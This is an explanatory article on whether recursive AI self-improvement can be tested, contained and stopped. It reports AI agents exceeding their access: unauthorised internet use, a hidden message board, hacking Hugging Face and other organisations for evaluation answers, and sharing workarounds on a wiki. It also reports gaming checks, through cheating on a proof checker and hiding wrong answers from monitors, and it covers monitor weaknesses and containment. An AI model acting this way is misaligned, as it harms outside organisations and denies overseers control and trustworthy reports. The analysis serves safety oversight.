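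AISI's result has important limits. The test involved no real system, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The wording of the task also mattered a great deal. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it might misbehave less if it treated the targets as real. However, AISI notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

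The blog post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's tests without being well aligned, even if it isn't faking. AISI's result makes this more plausible. Astra may have learned to leave one kind of forbidden target alone without learning the general principle. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match its own test, and acknowledges that two planted targets provide limited evidence about anything else.

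No list of tests can cover every situation. The new fault in GPT-6.1 would have been harder to catch if it had been of a kind that nobody at OpenAI measured. Outside testers help because they think of different situations, but they need time and access. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors work on Astra as an agent. It also found that the summaries of Astra's reasoning, which outsiders get instead of the full text, were missing for up to 80% of some long runs.

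### Testing the model and testing the process

All these tests examine a finished model, or one that is nearly finished. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, argue that research on RSI also needs to test the process that produces the model. They distinguish five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The final system is better than the first | Tests that played no part in choosing changes, marked by a grader that doesn't share the development grader's errors |
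| The system improves from round to round | The same independent test after every round |
| The process works repeatedly | At least two complete reruns, each with an independent test |
| The process gets better at making improvements | Earlier and later versions of the process start from the same system with the same budget, and researchers compare the results |
| These gains grow over time | Several comparisons of that kind in succession |

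Papers on recursive self-improvement test the improved system more often than the process that improves it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 papers, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Among those 90 papers, 90% tested the improved system in some way beyond the tasks used in development, but only 60% used tasks that had played no part in choosing changes, and 22% tested two or more complete reruns of the process. Of the 26 papers that claimed a better improvement process, 4 compared an earlier and a later version from the same starting point with the same budget.

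A human reader independently coded a random sample of the papers and found the same pattern, but with lower figures of 45% for tests on unused tasks and 14% for reruns. The papers are public research, so these shares may not reflect what leading companies do internally.

The paper is about whether systems become more capable, but the distinction between claims about a product and claims about a process also applies to safety. Even if GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's methods may not reliably produce better-aligned models. GPT-6.1 is evidence that they don't, because OpenAI produced this worse-aligned successor to Astra within weeks.

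When model generations are months apart, a developer can rely mainly on testing products, and an unreliable development process leads to some failed launches. With a new generation every week, slow tests by outsiders would not finish in time. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that can keep up with more frequent models, alongside slower examinations by experts. The automated tests could run on every generation, but they mostly detect faults that somebody has already thought of.

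A fast loop therefore needs both kinds of testing, and needs process testing much more than a slow loop does. The developer has to know how often the process produces a faulty successor and how often the developer's checks miss one. Simply counting successes takes a long time. Even if its checks never missed a fault, a developer would need 59 generations in a row without one to be 95% confident that fewer than one successor in 20 is faulty. At four generations a year, that would take almost 15 years.

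Small copies of the loop would provide evidence sooner, because researchers could rerun them many times with planted faults. Somebody would still have to judge whether the results apply to the full-sized loop. Developers can also test a model at several points during training, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own reasoning increased especially during reinforcement learning, a pattern that earlier models had not shown. Testing only the finished model would have revealed how much control Astra had, but not which stage of training to investigate.

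## Whether the process can be contained and stopped

If tests miss a fault, a developer can still limit the harm by restricting what a model can reach, noticing when it gets past the restrictions, and stopping it. Several companies had to do this in 2026, and enough dates are public to estimate how long it took them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack on Hugging Face to events two months earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents in a system they all used. More agents joined in, using the system as an improvised message board. On 26 May an agent gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

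One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security incident didn't know about the message board or didn't see its significance. That incident began on 4 July, when the agents' heavy activity knocked out the system they were using. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which also happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, the day OpenAI says the repair was completed, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

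OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Over the next few days they ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and login details. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, the same day that agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

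The alert therefore came 8 days after the break-in, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, and 68 days after the first message. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because some agents wrote quite openly that they were attacking a company outside the task. But OpenAI also used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack.

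The agents attacked Hugging Face to get answers to evaluation tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most agents already had the correct answer through cheating, but they carried on because they believed the grading program also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Agents that can't give up would also be a problem in automated AI research, where many tasks would turn out to be impossible because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work.

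### How long other incidents took to come out

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. Its staff found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April. Meta announced a similar incident on 5 August and blamed a misconfigured test for giving its Muse model internet access. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

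In another case, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in mid-June, although their task was supposed to give them read-only access to the internet. They used the posts to share answers and ways around their restrictions. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, reports that activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, but that the public learned of the incident from outside researchers. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident and says it is working out when and how to disclose such cases.

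On 20 September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within about five days (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

| Incident | What the agents reached | Who noticed | Time until the developer noticed | Time until the public knew |
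|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May | Three companies | Unpublished | Unpublished | About four months |
| Anthropic, tests since April | Three organisations | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Up to three or four months | Up to three or four months |
| OpenAI, mid-June | A German wiki | OpenAI and outside researchers | Unpublished | Roughly two to three months |
| OpenAI, 11 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 days | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for OpenAI's role |
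| OpenAI, 20 September | The internet, to a limited extent | OpenAI | Apparently less than a day | About five days |

OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It can be hard to establish whose agents were involved in an incident. The research lab Transluce reported that attempts to hack a Canadian government website resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute them to the company.

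### The delays compared with a generation

Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. OpenAI's alert came 68 days after the first message. A developer that takes that long to notice a problem may still be working on the same model if generations are three months apart, but if they are two weeks apart, it would have finished four successors and nearly finished a fifth.

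Research moves even faster. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers spent at most 48 hours on each search for a remedy, so agents could complete 34 such searches in a row in 68 days. Each search could build on the results of the previous one, including any that a faulty agent had made up.

A delay during training also gives the model time to learn the misbehaviour. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Training then reinforced the probing. Shutting down the computers doesn't undo what the model has learned. OpenAI quarantined the model's weights, which works if nothing else depends on them. In a fast loop, the model might already have written code or training data for its successor, and staff would have to trace and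 check all of it.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new model may do capabilities research. That would cover an 8-day delay, but not the delays of 54 and 68 days. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cover the 54-day delay, and also the 68-day delay if lawmakers set the wait to at least 68 days.

### Twenty-seven minutes in a simulated conference

People may have much less time than this if misbehaviour spreads from agent to agent. Google DeepMind ran a simulated mathematics conference in which 100 agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 statements. Some were simple and others were unsolved problems. Clark recounts that the instructions forbade cheating and warned that it would earn no credit. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages, and read every accepted proof in a shared library. They could also report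 problems to the organisers, but nobody read the reports as they came in.

The agents had solved 37 of the problems after 57 minutes, when one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The exploit spread through the library and later through messages. Within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

Only 14 agents cheated. Nine did so readily, and five hesitated but gave in because the cheats were taking credit for problems that honest agents were still working on. Another 24 refused and protested. Some filed formal complaints, one announced a boycott, and several suggested how to repair the checking program. But they could not remove a false proof or disqualify a cheat. The remaining 62 never noticed the cheating.

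This was one run, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* calls it a case study rather than a benchmark. Nobody was trying to intervene, so it didn't measure how fast people react, but it suggests how much time they might have. Under the procedure OpenAI has used since the July attack, which it explained in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. This is very fast by the standards of July, but the whole episode at the conference lasted less than 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

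The experiment also suggests an easy improvement, which is for an organiser to read the agents' complaints. Two dozen agents were reporting the cheating, so the organiser would have known about it early. With so many agents, however, somebody would have to work out which complaints were genuine, and a dishonest agent could file false ones.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI began stopping the July evaluations on the day of the alert. The next day it shut down the service that gives agents isolated computers to work on during training, then restored it with more restrictions. The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

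In August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company also held back its largest planned RL run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). But OpenAI said it had not paused all research, training or products, and smaller training runs and tests continued.

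The September pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the day of the incident.

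The value of a pause depends on how good the reasons are for ending it. In early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its security team could see and resumed the evaluations without understanding what the agents had been doing. The fixes failed almost immediately.

Before resuming in October, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, blocked internet access, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. It reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. These tests gave OpenAI a much better reason to resume than it had in July, because they used the sort of agents it had to contain. But a determined agent might still find a difficult route, and because the tests had just revealed several unknown flaws,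 there are probably others.

OpenAI used a similar method in July before it gave staff renewed access to a model that had misbehaved in long internal tasks. It replayed a small set of these incidents with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the cases they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model accessed other machines assigned to the employee it was working for and tried but failed to access other employees' machines, with no good reason for doing either. A replay can show that a developer has fixed a known problem, but not how the model will behave in new situations.

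Outsiders have had little opportunity to check any of this. OpenAI announced the October restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

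Anthropic took longer to acknowledge that it needed a pause. In August it said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step. He wants predictable slowdowns that others can verify and thinks the companies still lack serious preventive controls.

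On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had raised the safety and security standards it requires before such a run. The company says that no incident prompted the delay, and that it will extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens already moved. The company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

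The delay applies to one stage of one model's development. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. But it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the month pretraining was originally due to start. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes.

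Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. It concedes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even so, a postponement that can be planned months ahead is weak evidence that Anthropic could stop quickly in an emergency, when it would have to halt agents already at work, perhaps before anyone knew what they had done.

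### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra in August suggests that a partial stop can shift computing power to other models more than it reduces the total. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required staff to run it in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

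A 17.2% rise in the computing power used by the other models can make up for most of a 59.2% fall in Astra's because, as the published percentages imply, the other models started with almost three times as much. Out of every 100 chips in use before the restriction, about 25 were used for Astra and 75 for other models. A week later, about 10 were used for Astra and 88 for the others, so the total had fallen by only about 2%.

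The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is a little unfair, because this restriction was meant to keep a possibly dangerous model in a safer place and may have done so. But counting it as a slowdown of the loop would be a mistake, because researchers could go on training other models and testing ideas on them. Many of the results, such as a better training method or cleaner data, would still be useful for Astra's successor.

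The loop may have slowed by more than 2%, however. If the chips had been just as useful for other models, researchers would have had less reason to assign them to Astra in the first place. Suppose the chips that moved became half as valuable for research. The company would then have lost about 9% of the value of this work. (The one-half is only an assumption, and the figures cover a single week and only part of OpenAI's research.)

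The July shutdown had a larger effect because it affected a service that many training runs depended on. Restricting one model mostly changes which model the researchers use. To slow the whole loop, a developer has to restrict something that all its research needs, such as its total computing power or the systems its agents run on.

### Two readings of the record

OpenAI's actions after each alert are fairly good evidence that a developer can stop. In July, staff began to halt the evaluations on the day of the alert, even though agents had just gained control of a research cluster, which could have made a shutdown harder. The September pause seems to have begun on the day of the incident, and the company lost 11 days of work on its most valuable models. If the main fault was that evaluations were unmonitored, OpenAI has already corrected much of it by requiring monitoring for all training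 and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

The blogger thezvi draws a much darker conclusion from the same events in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He emphasises that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI detected this only after the attack on Hugging Face. One team had in fact seen part of the activity in May, but that is hardly more reassuring, because the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Better monitors alone would not have solved that problem.

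Both readings have merit, because stopping took hours or days while noticing often took weeks or months. A developer can probably tolerate such delays when generations are months apart and the agents do limited damage, though the organisations the agents hack may not. In a fast loop, several successors would exist by the time the developer noticed a problem, even if it then shut the system down promptly. The September incident suggests that detection has improved a great deal, but it is a single case, and of a kind that OpenAI had been looking for since July. The company has not published how many minutes or hours detection took.

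Outsiders also helped detect some of the incidents. Hugging Face saw the July intrusion before OpenAI understood it, independent researchers found the posts on the German wiki, and Google disclosed its incident after a newspaper asked. This was possible because the agents had left traces outside the developers' own systems. If an agent instead tampered with its successor's training data, all the traces would be inside the developer's systems, and only the developer could detect the tampering.

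## Which safeguards would have to exist first

Faults in one generation of models can stay hidden for weeks, so a developer needs safeguards in place before it speeds up recursive self-improvement. The leading companies accept this in principle. Their safety policies require stronger safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds, and the ability to do AI research is one of the capabilities they track.

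### Thresholds for AI research

The three best-known policies use different criteria:

- OpenAI has two levels in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. The sign of it is either an agent that outdoes human research scientists, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.
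- Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress.
- Google DeepMind, in the September 2025 version of its framework, separates AI that has made progress substantially faster than in the past from AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

These criteria imply different speeds. If a model generation took 20 weeks in 2024, a doubled pace would mean one every ten weeks, and OpenAI's Critical level would mean one every four. A six-week outside review could finish before the next generation at the first pace, but not at the second.

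Measuring acceleration also gives a late warning. If OpenAI took three months to be sure of a fivefold speed-up, the loop would complete about three more generations in that time. Superhuman research ability might show up sooner, but only in capability tests, and testers are running out of tasks that are hard enough.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. Safeguards during development matter because agents can do harm well before deployment, as they did at Hugging Face.

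None of the three companies seems to have announced that a model has crossed its threshold for AI research. OpenAI places Astra below High in that category. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, however, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives this as the reason for Astra's stronger safeguards. A model equally good at research but bad at hacking would have triggered much weaker safeguards under the same framework.

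OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, has three tiers for loss of control. A tier 2 model does sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. A tier 3 model outdoes the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

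Astra partly meets the definition of tier 2, since it can largely hide deliberate wrong answers from a monitor that reads its reasoning. But it couldn't hide attacks from monitors that also saw its actions, so it probably does not evade detection reliably across methods. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, which is a sensible way to handle doubtful cases.

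In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI has instead described its new practices in separate posts, which are more specific than the framework but presumably also easier to change.

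### What OpenAI does during training and use

On 29 September 2026, after that summer's incidents, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning (RL) on frontier models. They cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Alignment training should avoid teaching the model to cheat. According to The Indian Express, the main steps are to have people and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws, have graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and keep the model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate above which it cannot advance.

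OpenAI recommends testing containment by letting partly trained versions of the model attack their restricted environment and every service they could reach, such as a store of saved web pages. Staff then fix the weaknesses this exposes. Developers should also monitor agents live, alert a person when something looks wrong, and automatically pause the affected run. They should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, which would help investigators after a mistake like the accidental erasure of the agents' message board in July.

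Unlike the September guidelines, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, also covers the period after training, when staff begin to use the model. It describes four layers of protection: sandboxing (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach), monitoring, alignment, and controls on the wider system. How much OpenAI relies on each layer varies from stage to stage, and a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

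| Stage | What the model can reach | Where OpenAI puts most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring, because alignment is less certain |
| Internal use | More of the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, system controls and live monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and system controls, with monitoring in most settings |

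Internal use is the critical stage for recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI depends more on a model's alignment once the model can access the code that will go into its successor. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a misaligned model could quietly use that access to change a few numbers, bury inconvenient results, or steer researchers towards dead ends.

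OpenAI can now stop its models much faster. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a central "Control Room" can halt the output of models in research work within 35 seconds of an order, so individual research projects don't have to build their own off switches. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the same OpenAI post, adds that training stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

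Noticing a problem still takes longer than stopping it. OpenAI monitors its models at several levels: probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and that a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. That is much faster than the 68 days of the summer, but 18 minutes is still two-thirds of the time the agents at Google DeepMind's simulated conference needed to cheat on all the remaining problems. An internet connection is also easy to recognise as a breach, whereas a false number in a research report is hard to tell from a correct one.

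*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. If that applied to all of a developer's work and the number of chips stayed the same, the developer would get through about 83% as much research as before. A company that worries about its models can accept that slowdown, but in a race with competitors it would be tempted to cut the monitoring.

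### Safety cases and their critics

Engineers in other industries write safety cases, which set out the evidence that their precautions are enough. A list of precautions alone doesn't show this. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

OpenAI announced in November that it had introduced safety cases. Two months earlier it had called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. OpenAI's governance framework already requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks. The justification must include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

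*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with those in older industries and finds that AI researchers use the term but leave out much of the method. Its main criticism is that AI researchers mostly concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas safety engineers begin a case at the start of development and keep it up to date until the system is retired. The researchers treat the model as safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one step in the argument that it is safe.

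They also object to gaps in the reasoning. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which people produce the case to approve what they have already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing safety cases is bad for people's thinking, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

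The criticism is of published research, so it may not describe what companies do internally, and OpenAI's reviews at each stage partly address it. But without a theory of generalisation, AI developers mostly can't predict how a design decision will affect safety, whereas aircraft engineers can do so fairly well. A developer could document every decision from the start and still not know how those decisions will affect safety. Starting the safety case earlier would help developers catch careless choices, but it would not provide the theory they need to predict those effects.

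### A safety case for one turn of the loop

Suppose a developer has trained Model B with a lot of help from an older model, and now wants B to spend three months helping to build Model C. The top claim in the developer's safety case could be that this is acceptably safe as long as B works in closed environments, people choose the research, and C does no work until it has its own safety case.

Four smaller claims have to support this one:

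| Claim | Evidence it would need | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: B very rarely falsifies or sabotages research | Low fault rates in realistic tests, and a reason to expect the same in real work | Low rates in some tests, which models often recognise as tests |
| Detection: if B does so, people find out before the result affects C | Planted faults of many kinds, and the share that everyday monitors catch | Good results for conspicuous actions, poor ones for deliberate underperformance |
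| Containment: B can't reach outside systems or alter its monitors, the records or C's tests | Attempts to break out by models at least as capable as B, checked by outsiders | Such attempts by OpenAI's own models, with little outside checking |
| Reversal: staff can stop B, trace its work and rebuild C without it | Timed drills, complete records and clean copies of C | Fast stops and better records, but apparently no published drill |

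The developer could put a number on the alignment claim, for example that B falsifies fewer than one research result in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 3,000 test runs with no falsifications. Astra's 17 falsifications in Apollo Research's 10,000 runs would support a claim of fewer than one in 350, but not fewer than one in 1,000.

Even the weaker claim requires the developer to argue that Astra would behave the same way when it didn't suspect a test, because it often recognised Apollo's. OpenAI's replays of real coding tasks support that argument a little, but they didn't cover three months of research on a successor. Feakins and colleagues want to see this kind of argument written out.

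How much the remaining faults matter depends on how many the monitors catch and where the missed ones fall. If B produces 10,000 results and falsifies them at Astra's rate, 17 will be false. Monitors that catch 90% of these would miss about two, and monitors that catch 10% would miss about 15. Even two false results could invalidate the whole safety case if they were in the tests that decide whether C is safe, though they would hardly affect C if they were in minor experiments. People should therefore repeat the deciding tests themselves.

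Based on OpenAI's results so far, a developer could reasonably claim that it would notice B deleting a dataset, but not yet that it would notice B doing mediocre safety research when B was capable of better.

Containment is harder inside the loop than in an ordinary test because B's job is to build C, so the developer can't simply keep the two apart. The developer can still keep B away from the hidden tests, the monitors and the records. OpenAI's exercises, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from, are the right kind of evidence about the outer barrier. There is less public evidence about the internal barriers, and METR and Redwood Research have not verified OpenAI's repairs to them.

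Reversal has the least public evidence behind it. Stopping B in 35 seconds does not remove what it has already contributed to C. Suppose C begins training on data from B on day 20, and staff discover a serious fault on day 60. If they have a copy of C from day 20 and a full list of B's contributions, they can restore that copy and lose 40 days of work. Without the list, they may not know which copy is clean. If each generation took two weeks, C would have been finished long before day 60, and staff would also have to trace B's influence through several later models.

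With three-month generations and people reviewing the important work, the case is incomplete, but a cautious reviewer might accept it if B were only slightly more capable than a model the developer already knew well. The same evidence would not support a loop with a new generation every two weeks, because the developer would not have enough time to detect problems and reverse them. The case should therefore lapse automatically under stated conditions, for example if B recognises more tests than its predecessor did, if monitors catch fewer planted faults, or if a generation becomes shorter than the time needed to trace a model's work.

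### The same model in different loops

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has begun a project on the oversight of RSI. In *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the project's team sees broad agreement that RSI needs a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". How people use a model can matter as much as how capable it is. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to tell routine AI development apart from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

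The developers' thresholds mostly classify models by what they can do or how much they speed up research, but the evidence a developer needs also depends on how the model is configured. Suppose two companies have identical models. At one, a programmer reads every change before it goes into the successor. At the other, the model applies any change that passes an automatic test. A test of the model's ability would give the same result at both companies, but the first has to show that its programmers catch faults and have enough time to read each change properly. The second has to show that its automatic test catches faults and that the model can't influence the test.

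The degrees of closure that Chen and colleagues describe would be a good basis for rules. A developer could need one safety case to let a model propose changes, a stronger one to let it apply them, and the strongest to let it alter how changes are judged. These rules could begin to apply once a model reaches an ability threshold.

### A limit on capability

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also propose limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman would also require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

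They want the overall limit because they think something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. Conitzer has a similar worry about AI whose concepts people can't follow. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

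The most important detail is how to measure capability. OpenAI's leaders favour perplexity, used alongside other tests. A pretrained model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicted the fragments that really followed:

loss = −(average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next

perplexity = e^loss

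A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 0 would mean the model predicted everything with certainty. OpenAI measured its models on parts of its internal code it had kept out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the losses below. If the losses use natural logarithms, each corresponds to a typical probability that the model assigned to the right fragment.

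| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the right fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Progress in prediction should therefore show when surprising new abilities are likely. He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace advances in monitoring.

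Unlike some of the alternatives, the measure works the same way whether people or AI did the research, so nobody has to decide how much of the work was automated. Gains in efficiency would also show up in the loss, whereas a limit on the size of training runs misses them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

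Pachocki acknowledges the measure's weaknesses. His most practical doubt is about comparing companies, which test their models on different data and train them on different mixtures of text and code. A model trained on more code would tend to predict code better without being more capable overall. According to Mint's *Explained*, he believes that developers can find measures that transfer between companies if they commit to transparency. Infocom notes that nobody outside OpenAI can currently verify the company's figures, because they come from private code.

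He also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, that it misses the gains from written reasoning, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach that minimum, smaller and smaller improvements in loss could bring larger jumps in ability. Evenly spaced limits would then allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability between them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that developers must avoid RSI without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the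 Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

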